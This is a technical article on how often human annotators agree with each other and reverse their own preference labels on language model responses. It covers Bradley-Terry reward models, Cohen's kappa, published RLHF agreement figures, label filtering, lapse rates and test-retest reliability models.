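# How often annotators reverse their own preference labels on language model responses

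## Preference labels and how often different annotators agree

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Companies that build language models collect tens of thousands of these labels because no program can check the quality of much of what people ask for, such as stories, advice and summaries. A person who reads two answers, however, can usually pick one. The companies then use the labels to guide the model's training, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

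Two annotators who compare the same pairs of language model responses usually prefer the same response in roughly 60 to 75 percent of pairs, and researchers have published this agreement rate for many datasets. They know much less about how often one annotator reverses their choice when shown the same pair again. That reversal rate would help show how much disagreement comes from annotators' own inconsistency and how much from lasting differences between people. Few studies have measured it directly for language model responses, and those studies are small, so evidence from older fields, such as survey research and experimental economics, has to fill part of the gap.

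### From a choice to a training signal

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF at the AI company OpenAI to train a model that summarises posts from the discussion site Reddit. They took a post and two summaries of it, written by some version of the model or by the author of the post, and showed them to a hired labeler, who chose the better one. With many such choices they trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number. Training adjusts these scores until the following formula predicts the labels as well as it can:

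P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two summaries. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn a difference between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen over the other. Equal scores give each summary a 50 percent chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. In the last step, the researchers trained the summarising model itself. It wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

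The probability in that formula can reflect disagreement between annotators or inconsistency within each annotator. A gap of 1 fits a population in which 73 percent of annotators would always choose A and 27 percent would always choose B. It fits equally well a population of identical annotators who each choose A 73 percent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) checked the formula against labels collected at Anthropic, another AI company, and found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted the share of matching labels very well. Both populations would produce that fit, so it doesn't show whether individual annotators are consistent.

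Annotators give preference labels in several forms, and the form affects every agreement figure below. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, so that they could read the prompt once and judge more answers for the same effort. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs that cannot contradict one another, so the number of pairs overstates the number of separate judgments. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose one of two replies at each turn, and marked how strongly they preferred it; Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest mark. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in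 *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, offered six answers from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid.

In some of the best-known work, most pairs got one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible, and drew only 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a pool shared with other labelers. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5 percent of their queries to five people each. NVIDIA, by contrast, had three to five annotators label every pair. All of these repeated labels came from different people, so they show where annotators disagree with each other but not whether any one annotator would give the same answer again.

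Stiennon and colleagues worried about change over time, which they called labeler drift. In most batches they included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by the posts' authors, and they tracked how often labelers preferred one kind to the other. That rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group's overall standards did not shift. But many individual judgments could still have reversed, as long as about as many changed in each direction.

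An annotator *flips* when they see the same pair twice and choose the other response the second time. The *flip rate* is the share of repeated pairs that annotators flip on, and *self-agreement* is the share that they give the same label both times. These two rates add up to 100 percent when annotators must choose one of the two responses, but they can add up to less when ties are allowed, because a change from "A is better" to "tie" counts as neither and must be counted separately. *Between-annotator agreement* is the share of pairs that two different annotators give the same label.

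### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters annotators when there are only two possible answers, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed share of matching labels is p_o, and p_e is the share that would match if both annotators answered at random but chose each label as often as they usually do. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs, each chooses the left-hand response on 50 of them, and their labels match on 73. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which means their agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

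The even split in that example is close to what happens in practice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second response won 41.6 percent of tasks, the first won 36.5 percent, and the rest were ties. With ties excluded, chance agreement at those frequencies is 50.2 percent.

Datasets that record the strength of a preference often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a mismatch by the square of the distance between the two answers on the scale. A mismatch between "Response 1 is much better" and "Response 2 is much better" therefore lowers the kappa far more than a mismatch between two slight preferences. The penalty depends on this distance, not on whether the annotators favour the same response. Two annotators who both favour Response 1, one by a lot and one slightly, lower the kappa at least as much as two who slightly favour opposite responses. A weighted kappa cannot be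 converted into a percentage of matching choices, and the kappas reported for the NVIDIA datasets are not comparable with the 0.46 above.

### The published figures

Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, four later works report raw percentages of agreement. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) judged helpfulness and safety in separate questions and, for comparison, gave a single overall preference in another round. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four native English speakers with university degrees labelled each pair. *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, used student annotators. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three doctoral students label 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts.

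| Source | Who is compared with whom | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | labelers with each other | most cheerful of four texts / best of four summaries | 38% / 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | authors with labelers | same | 44% / 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | authors with each other | same | 62% / 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with researchers | better of two summaries | 73% |
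| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with each other | same | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labelers who produced the training data, with each other | responses to user prompts | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labelers hired only for evaluation, with each other | same | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | better of two chat replies | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers with each other | helpfulness / safety / overall preference | 69.0% / 66.5% / 61.7% |
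| *HREF* | each annotator with the rest of the group | better of two responses | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | students with each other | helpfulness / harmlessness | 70% / 86% |
| Jin and colleagues | three doctoral students, two at a time | better of two responses, or a tie | 76.7% to 80.0% |

The four-way figures look worse than they are, since guessing would give 25 percent and not 50. With 25 percent as the chance level, the kappa formula turns the authors' 62 percent into 0.49, slightly above the 0.46 that goes with 73 percent on a two-way choice. The labelers' 38 percent becomes 0.17, which is poor by any reckoning. (The main text of that paper attributes the 38 and 46 percent to authors and labelers. The appendix attributes them to pairs of labelers; it has the full breakdown and is the likelier to be right.)

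Jin and colleagues describe 60 to 75 percent as the range commonly reported, citing Bai, Ouyang and one further group. The range is a fair but loose summary, because the figures near its two ends measure different things. The 63 percent from Bai and colleagues is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers who had not been selected for agreement and who used their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. It also rests on about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were an unlucky draw, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. The 73 percent from Ouyang and colleagues is the agreement among contractors who had passed a screening test and shared detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. A second group in the same project, who worked only on evaluation and had not passed a screening test, agreed with each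 other more.

The agreement of nearly 80 percent in *TaP* is high, though with 300 pairs each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the differences among the three students are not meaningful. Agreement may be high because three people with the same training in the same field share more standards than a crowd does. The pairs may also have been easier to judge. *TaP* drew its responses from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so some pairs must have differed clearly in quality.

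Agreement also depends on what annotators have to judge, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was lower on overall preference than on helpfulness or harm alone, as one would expect if people weigh safety differently. The crowdworkers in that study agreed slightly less about harm than about helpfulness, whereas the students in *RMB* agreed 16 points more about harm. The students had first picked the five most important features from a list for each prompt, which may have raised their agreement but can hardly explain the gap between harm and helpfulness.

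### Agreement with a researcher, a majority or another annotator

Some of the spread in agreement rates comes from how agreement is calculated. Suppose a share s of all annotators would choose response A from a pair, with s above one half. Two annotators drawn at random agree with each other with probability s² + (1 − s)², while one annotator drawn at random agrees with the majority with probability s. At s = 0.84, these probabilities are 73 percent and 84 percent. Two papers that report 73 percent and 84 percent agreement may therefore have equally divided annotators.

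The agreement rate rises further if the annotator's own label counts towards the majority. Three people who chose between two labels by coin toss would each match the majority label 75 percent of the time. The leave-one-out measure in *HREF* avoids this inflation by comparing each annotator only with the others.

How often a labeler agrees with a researcher depends on the researcher as well as the labeler. Suppose that every pair has one answer that a careful reader would reach, and that labelers reach it 80 percent of the time and researchers 90 percent, independently of one another. Two labelers will then agree on 68 percent of pairs, a labeler and a researcher on 74 percent, and two researchers on 82 percent. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment figures follow this order, but their summary figures do not. On summaries, the labelers agreed with each other on 46 percent of queries and with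 the authors on only 38 percent, although the authors agreed with each other on 61 percent. Labelers who shared a habit that the authors lacked would produce such a pattern. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked whether a summary copied sentences from the post, as a quick way to make sure that it was accurate. The eight-point gap is not decisive, given margins of 2 and 5 points on the two figures, but it is enough to show that agreement among labelers can reflect a shared shortcut as well as shared good judgment.

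After that experience, the OpenAI group changed its methods. Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers to match the researchers' judgments, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. On comparisons between summaries from a single model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points). These errors are too large to conclude that the labelers did better than the researchers, but the researchers disagreed with each other often enough that it is hard to treat their judgments as a fixed standard.

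Stiennon and colleagues also took the majority choice where three labelers had judged the same comparison, which raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If the researchers' answers were fixed and correct, and each labeler independently matched them with probability 0.72 on every pair, the majority should match on 81 percent of pairs. If the researchers were as unreliable as the labelers, the expected figure would be about 78 percent, which is closer to the measured 77. This calculation is only a rough guide, because variation in difficulty between real comparisons also shrinks the gain from a majority. But the result is compatible with the researchers being no more reliable than the labelers.

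### Difficulty, ties and filtering

The biggest influence on agreement may be how far apart the two responses are. In the summarisation study, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, while the most proficient agreed with them about 85 percent of the time on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries that one trained model had produced with a lot of randomness. The easiest were between a summary sampled from a weaker model and one written by the post's author. Agreement among the researchers varied similarly, from about 65 to about 80 percent. In *HREF*, agreement among annotators ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent depending on the type of task.

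Agreement rates therefore depend partly on the models that wrote the responses. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted labels less accurately when both responses had high scores. They thought this might be because good responses are harder to tell apart, closer in score, and rarer in the training data. If good responses are harder to tell apart, agreement will fall as a team's models improve, even if its annotation standards stay the same.

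The handling of ties affects the agreement rate more directly. If 20 of 100 pairs are toss-ups for everyone and two annotators agree on the other 80 four times out of five, requiring a choice on every pair gives an agreement rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74 percent. Excluding the toss-ups raises it to 80 percent, though the annotators are no better at judging. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either party expressed indifference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues instead removed the tie option to make annotators commit to a preference and look harder at small differences. Jin and colleagues kept the tie as a third answer, which lowers chance agreement below 50 percent and makes their agreement rate of nearly 80 percent more impressive than it would be with a forced choice.

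Filtering labels after collection can also raise measured agreement, as the NVIDIA datasets show most clearly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the weighted kappa of the raw labels was 0.489. For each pair, Wang and colleagues then kept the three labels that agreed most with one another and discarded the pair if these spanned more than two points on the scale, which removed 10 percent of tasks. For example, a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be discarded because its three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This filtering raised kappa to 0.843. They next excluded the 22 percent of pairs whose average label rounded to zero, typically because annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions, and kappa reached 0.878.

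That first step would raise agreement even if the labels contained no information. If five people each toss a coin, at least three get the same result, so keeping the three most similar tosses always yields perfect agreement. Real labels are on a six-point scale rather than two-sided, and not every pair had five of them, but the effect is in the same direction. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a successor dataset of about 40,000 pairs, and between 0.857 and 0.897 for its parts. They describe this as high reliability and attribute it to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter. The kappa covers only the labels that the filter kept, so it can't show how much of the agreement is due to the annotators.

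Human review similarly raises agreement between annotators. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings of single responses rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the labelling company had put every annotation through at least two human reviews.

The discarded pairs, on which annotators slightly preferred opposite responses, are probably the ones a person would be most likely to label differently on another day. A dataset without them will therefore make annotators look more consistent than they are. Wang and colleagues removed these pairs as a likely source of noise. Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate, and that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping.

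The strength of preference that annotators report is also an unreliable measure of how close two responses are in quality. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, ratings for the general, science and coding pairs peak near "better" on either side of the scale, while ratings for the multilingual pairs cluster around zero. Different companies supplied the annotators for these two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to express stronger preferences, though they also acknowledge that the prompts differed.

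### Is disagreement systematic?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most dissenting labels are not errors, although standard practice averages them away as if they were. They obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has four annotators on each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five on each of 12,000, including pairs that the published version leaves out. With all annotations included, weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the figures for filtered data.

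A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the labels were ties or only slight preferences. By that definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. On 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

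To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause, and a pair could have more than one. Differences in length and detail were the most common cause, present in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format, ambiguous prompts and taste in creative writing also came up often, and in MultiPref so did the way a model refused a request. Errors in a response, which one annotator might notice and another miss, played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers conclude that over 75 percent of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preference rather than annotation mistakes.

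The Bradley-Terry reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained gave similar score gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they all agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label separately. Using small score gaps to identify the pairs with disagreement worked slightly worse than guessing, with values between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response reached between 0.58 and 0.65.

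The list of causes is persuasive about what annotators disagree over, but weaker on whether they would keep disagreeing. Researchers assigned the causes by looking at the responses, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). When one response is long and the other short, labels could split because some annotators consistently prefer brevity, or because each annotator sees the case for both and chooses differently from one day to the next. Ziegler and colleagues described the second problem in their own labeling. Each candidate summary had some defect, and even honest labelers, including the authors, found it hard to weigh one defect against another consistently.

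Some evidence also suggests that fixed tastes are not the main explanation, at least for summaries. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time when they discussed comparisons with each other, and 65 to 80 percent of the time when they did not. One researcher may have pointed out an inaccuracy that another had missed, or one may have given way. Neither would normally change a firm preference for short answers. The result may not apply to crowd workers judging open-ended chat, because the researchers were colleagues who had written their own definition of a good summary, and the crowd workers have no such definition to consult.

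Lasting differences between annotators are most likely in the 11 and 15 percent of pairs on which they had significant preferences for opposite responses, since near-indifference doesn't explain those disagreements well. Some could still come from careless reading or a wrong click. Checking whether a preference lasts would require a second label from the same person, but every label on these pairs came from a different person.

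## What flip rates and disagreement between people imply about each other

Under a simple model of choice, the flip rate can be no higher than the rate at which different annotators disagree. The difference between the two rates measures how far annotators' lasting preferences differ.

### From one annotator to a pool

Suppose that an annotator who sees responses A and B picks A with probability p, and that a second showing is a fresh draw with the same p. This *choice probability* need not come from anything like a coin toss in the annotator's head. They may notice a mistake in A on one reading and miss it on another. They flip by choosing A and then B, with probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, with the same probability:

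flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

An annotator with p = 0.5 flips half the time. The flip rate is still 42 percent at p = 0.7, then falls to 32 percent at 0.8 and 9.5 percent at 0.95. Self-agreement at p = 0.8 is therefore 68 percent, although the annotator would pick A on 80 percent of showings in the long run. That 80 percent is the annotator's *response stability*, the share of showings on which they give their more frequent answer. Response stability is always at least as high as self-agreement.

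Now take a pool of annotators whose choice probabilities for this pair average m. Two different annotators drawn at random both pick A with probability m² and both pick B with probability (1 − m)²:

between-annotator agreement = m² + (1 − m)² = 1 − 2m + 2m²

One annotator who sees the pair twice gives matching labels with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p + 2p². The average of this over the pool is 1 − 2m + 2 × (average of p²). Subtracting one rate from the other leaves twice the difference between the average of p² and m², and that difference is the variance of p:

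self-agreement − between-annotator agreement = 2 × variance of p across annotators

The same equation holds for a whole dataset, with the variance averaged over pairs. In a small pool, it is exact if the variance is calculated with a divisor of n − 1 instead of n. The variance includes only differences between annotators on the same pair. If A is clearly better in one pair and B in the next, p differs greatly between the two pairs, but the variance is zero as long as all annotators have the same p on each pair.

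Very different pools can therefore produce the same agreement between people, as these three show for a single pair.

| Annotators in the pool | Between-annotator agreement | Flip rate | 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pick A 80% of the time | 68% | 32% | 0 |
| Seven eighths pick A 90% of the time, one eighth 10% of the time | 68% | 18% | 0.14 |
| Four fifths always pick A, one fifth always pick B | 68% | 0% | 0.32 |

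In the top row, all the disagreement between annotators comes from inconsistency that they share. In the bottom row, it all comes from fixed differences, and nobody flips. More generally, the disagreement rate equals the flip rate plus twice the variance. If annotators disagree on 27 percent of pairs and flip on 20 percent, inconsistency accounts for 20 of the 27 points and lasting differences for the other 7.

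*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) both separate noise from real differences between people, and attribute disagreement on subjective questions to those differences. But even when a question has no correct answer, the same person may answer it differently the second time.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate noise from systematic disagreement with a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds. On synthetic data with systematic disagreement, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining labels. But two people with the same background may have lasting differences in taste. Having each person label the same items again would measure those differences without assuming which groups share a taste.

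### The ceiling on flip rates

A variance cannot be negative, so the flip rate cannot exceed the rate at which annotators in the same pool disagree with each other. If annotators agree 73 percent of the time, the flip rate is at most 27 percent, and if they agree 63 percent of the time, it is at most 37 percent. Neither figure sets a minimum, because annotators with fixed and opposing tastes disagree but never flip. Published agreement rates therefore rule out very high flip rates, but any rate below about a third is still possible.

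The ceiling depends on several assumptions, including that both rates refer to the same pairs and the same pool of annotators. Agreement on a filtered dataset therefore sets no limit on flips among the pairs that the filter removed. The 63 percent that Bai and colleagues reported doesn't come from a single pool, because it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Suppose each crowdworker picks A 60 percent of the time and researchers always pick A. The two groups agree on 60 percent of labels, but the crowdworkers flip 48 percent of the time, above the 40 percent that the ceiling would allow. The limit of 37 percent applies to Anthropic's crowdworkers only if they agreed with one another at least 63 percent of the time.

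The two showings must also be independent, and memory can easily prevent this. Suppose all annotators have p = 0.8, and that on half of the second showings they recognise the pair and repeat their earlier label. The flip rate drops from 32 percent to 16 percent, while agreement between annotators stays at 68 percent. Anyone who applied the variance equation would conclude that half of the disagreement came from lasting differences, although these annotators are identical. The ceiling still holds, but memory makes people look more settled in their preferences, and more different from each other, than they are.

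Repeating the same mistake also raises an annotator's self-agreement. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response will never flip if both showings have the same layout, and will seem to have the firmest preferences in the pool. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, Smith and Stephenson studied repeated questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households, and for this reason warned against treating consistency as accuracy.

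The last assumption is that choice probabilities stay the same between showings. If they change, the flip rate for one pair becomes

flip rate = average disagreement rate + (change in m)² − 2 × covariance

The disagreement rate here is the average of the rates at the two showings. The covariance measures how strongly annotators who favoured A more than others did at the first showing still do so at the second. If p does not change between showings, the covariance equals the variance of p, and the equation reduces to the earlier one. If annotators drift in unrelated directions, the covariance shrinks towards zero and the flip rate rises towards the disagreement rate, but not above it.

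A shift that all annotators share can push the flip rate above the ceiling. Suppose everyone picks A 90 percent of the time at first, then learns that a claim in A is doubtful and picks it 50 percent of the time. Disagreement is 18 percent at the first showing and 50 percent at the second, an average of 34 percent. The change in m adds 0.4², or 16 points, which brings the flip rate to 50 percent. In the extreme case, every annotator picks A at the first showing and B at the second, so disagreement is zero both times and the flip rate is 100 percent.

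Allowing ties changes the argument only slightly. With three possible answers, self-agreement minus between-annotator agreement equals the sum of the variances of the three answer probabilities. The ceiling then applies to the combined rate of flips and moves to or from a tie, so the limit on flips alone is looser than it looks.

### Flips predicted by the Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, the choice probability and the flip rate both depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The last column below adds a 10 percent chance that any label is random.

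| Score gap | Chance of picking the higher-scoring response | Flip rate | Flip rate with 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 41% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 17% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 10% |

Even a careful annotator whose choices follow this formula will therefore flip often on close pairs. A flip on a pair with a gap of 1 isn't evidence of a bad annotator, and a batch of such pairs with no flips would be suspicious. In the one small re-test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), self-agreement was lower, as expected, on pairs where people had first called one response only slightly better.

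Close pairs may also be common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimated preference probabilities for four datasets of language model responses, using either the probabilities supplied with the data or the output of a reward model. In three of the four datasets, most pairs had no clearly preferable response.

But these estimates don't reliably predict how often an individual reverses a label. Liu and colleagues interpret the probability p as the share of the population that prefers a response. The formula 2p(1 − p) then gives the rate at which two people disagree, so the flip rates in the table are upper limits. They are predictions only if all annotators have the same choice probability, or if the scores come from one person's labels.

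Annotators may also agree about which response is better and by how much, but differ in how reliably they choose it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that replaces human annotators with simulated ones, models this with a constant β that multiplies the score gap. At β = 0 the simulated annotator chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes nearly certain to choose the higher-scoring option. On a pair with a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 1 flips 39 percent of the time and an annotator with β = 3 only 9 percent. Differences in β add to the variance of p, so the variance can be positive even when all annotators agree on which response is better.

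### Lapses

In the Bradley-Terry model, flips almost vanish once the score gap is large enough, but people sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for such mistakes when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula but assumed a constant 10 percent chance that the person answered at random.

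A label that an annotator gives without regard to the responses is a *lapse*. If lapses occur with probability ε and pick each response equally often, the choice probability becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε/2

If an annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time (ε = 0.1), the choice probability on an obvious pair falls from 1 to only 0.95, because half of the random answers are right. The flip rate on that pair is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. Lapses don't change the flip rate on a toss-up, because the annotator is already choosing at random.

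The lapse rate can therefore be calculated from obvious pairs. If f is the flip rate on them, the lapse rate is ε = 1 − √(1 − 2f), so a flip rate of 9.5 percent gives a lapse rate of 10 percent. Close pairs aren't enough to determine it, because a flip rate of 41 percent could come from a gap of 1 with a 10 percent lapse rate or from a slightly smaller gap with no lapses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) estimates the lapse rate from the labels themselves, and notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10 percent. *B-Pref* has a separate mistake probability, which reverses the label instead of making it random. A 5 percent chance of reversal has the same effect as a 10 percent lapse rate, so a mistake probability has to be doubled before it is compared with a lapse rate.

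The flip rate on obvious pairs also depends on how lapses are spread among annotators. If every annotator lapses 10 percent of the time, the flip rate is 9.5 percent. If one annotator in ten answers everything at random and the other nine never lapse, the average lapse rate is still 10 percent, but the flip rate is only 5 percent, because the random annotator flips on half of the pairs and the others on none. Two annotators chosen at random still disagree 9.5 percent of the time, so the remaining 4.5 points appear as a difference between annotators. The variance in the equation above therefore includes differences in care as well as taste, and it overstates how much annotators differ in what they want from a model if some of them barely read the responses.

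Liu and colleagues propose duplicate pairs as a test of annotators' care. In their model, the annotator treats a share η of pairs carefully and labels the rest by coin toss. Even on a careful pair, they guess with probability δ when asked to match their earlier label, which gives

self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Only the product η(1 − δ) affects the result. At 68 percent self-agreement that product is 0.36. An annotator who reads every pair carefully but is often near-indifferent, with η = 1 and δ = 0.64, would score exactly the same as one with settled preferences who reads only 36 percent of pairs. (The formula also treats carelessness as a property of the pair and not of each showing, so with δ = 0 a 10 percent lapse rate produces 5 percent flips instead of 9.5.)

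Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small because a committed annotator should be consistent over time. They find that self-consistency checks have the greatest advantage over expert inspection on pairs that split the population evenly. But individual annotators may well be nearly indifferent on those pairs too, which would make δ large. They also propose paying annotators according to how well they do on these checks. A company that did so without including obvious pairs could penalise people for being honestly undecided. It would also give annotators a reason to remember their answers or adopt a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

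### What a third showing adds

Lapses and near-indifference both make an annotator's answers vary at random, while the probability of choosing each response stays the same. A *preference change* shifts that probability. Having an annotator label the same pair twice isn't enough to tell random variation from a preference change, which Smith and Stephenson called the fundamental problem of test-retest designs.

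Suppose that annotators label each pair twice, that their labels split evenly between the left-hand and right-hand response, and that they flip on 18 percent of pairs. They may have fixed preferences and give the wrong label 10 percent of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Or they may never give a wrong label but change their minds on 18 percent of pairs. In both cases, 41 percent of pairs get left twice, 41 percent get right twice, and 9 percent switch in each direction, so no analysis of two labels per pair could tell the explanations apart.

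Showing each pair a third time, after another interval of the same length, distinguishes random errors from changing preferences. If preferences are fixed and errors are random, the first and third labels match on 82 percent of pairs, just as consecutive labels do. If preferences change, they have had twice as long to do so. With an independent 18 percent chance of change in each interval, the first and third labels differ when exactly one change has occurred. That happens on 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or 29.5 percent, of pairs, so self-agreement falls to 70.5 percent.

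The sociologist David Heise turned this reasoning into a formula in 1969, for surveys that put the same question to the same people three times. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out his model. Each observed answer is a true score plus an error, and the true score may change from one wave of the survey to the next. If r₀₁, r₁₂ and r₀₂ are the correlations between the answers at waves 0, 1 and 2, then

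reliability = r₀₁ × r₁₂ / r₀₂

Reliability is the share of variation in the answers that comes from true scores rather than error. Dividing r₀₁ by the reliability gives the stability of the true score between the first two waves, and dividing r₁₂ by it gives the stability between the last two. For labels that split evenly between two responses, the correlation is 2 × self-agreement − 1, so the correlations in the example can be converted directly to self-agreement rates.

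| Source of flips | Self-agreement, neighbouring showings | Self-agreement, first and third showings | Reliability | Stability over one interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation only | 82% | 82% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Preference change only | 82% | 70.5% | 1 | 0.64 |
| Both | 82% | 75.6% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the mixed case, random variation alone would make annotators flip on 10 percent of pairs, and their preferences change on 10 percent of pairs in each interval. Together these produce flips on slightly less than 20 percent of pairs, because a random flip sometimes cancels out a preference change.

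Heise's formula requires that errors at different waves are unrelated, that the first true score affects the third only through the second, and that reliability is the same in every wave. If reliability varies, the formula gives its value for the middle wave. Memory violates the first condition, because someone who misread a response may remember the resulting choice and repeat it. With three waves, the model fits any three correlations exactly, so its fit is no evidence that these conditions hold. Hout and Hastings suspected that the recession had violated the second condition for questions about employment. As a check, they used facts that cannot change, such as a person's birthplace, which should have a stability of 1.

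Hout and Hastings applied the model to 265 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Average reliability was 0.88 for facts and 0.66 for attitudes. The model can also produce impossible estimates, such as a reliability of 10.0 for one question, when the maximum is 1. Dividing by r₀₂ magnifies sampling error when that correlation is small, which is a serious problem for a re-test of preference labels with only a few dozen pairs.

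Reliability can be low even when annotators are careful. For a single pair of responses with no preference change, reliability equals (self-agreement − between-annotator agreement) / (1 − between-annotator agreement), which is the kappa formula with between-annotator agreement as its baseline. If every annotator has an 80 percent chance of picking A each time, self-agreement is 68 percent, but reliability is zero because an annotator's first label predicts their second no better than another annotator's label would.

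Annotators' memory of their earlier labels raises self-agreement at short intervals and then fades, so a fall from 90 percent after an hour to 80 percent after a week could come from forgetting, with no change in preference. Once people have forgotten the pairs, self-agreement stays level if their labels vary only at random, but keeps falling if changes in their preferences accumulate. A further drop between one month and three would therefore be much better evidence of change than a drop in the first week. Temporary changes, such as moods, are harder to detect because self-agreement may level off with them too.

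### Repeats within and between sessions

Psychologists who study choices between gambles have another way to separate random variation from change. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes experiments that show each choice problem at least twice within a session, with many other problems in between, and then repeat the procedure in later sessions. The analysis assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session and may change from one session to the next. If the person truly prefers B in a share q of sessions, and gives the wrong answer with probability e, then

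P(B twice) = q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e²

P(A then B) = P(B then A) = e(1 − e)

The flip rate within a session is 2e(1 − e), which does not depend on q. Repeats within a session therefore measure error alone, whereas those between sessions also reflect change.

Birnbaum illustrates the point with an invented participant who completes 20 blocks of trials and sees one problem twice in each. The participant picks A both times in the first 8 blocks and B both times in the remaining 12. If they had a constant 60 percent chance of choosing B, we would expect them to flip within a block 48 percent of the time, but they never do. Their answers from two different blocks drawn at random, however, differ about half the time. The total number of times they chose each option doesn't show this pattern. For the same reason, a response stability of 60 percent cannot show whether a person is nearly indifferent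 or has changed their mind once.

The model can also be tested, because it implies that labels within a session should change from A to B as often as from B to A. A clear imbalance would count against it. Learning, fatigue or a habit of choosing one side could cause such an imbalance if the order or layout changes between showings.

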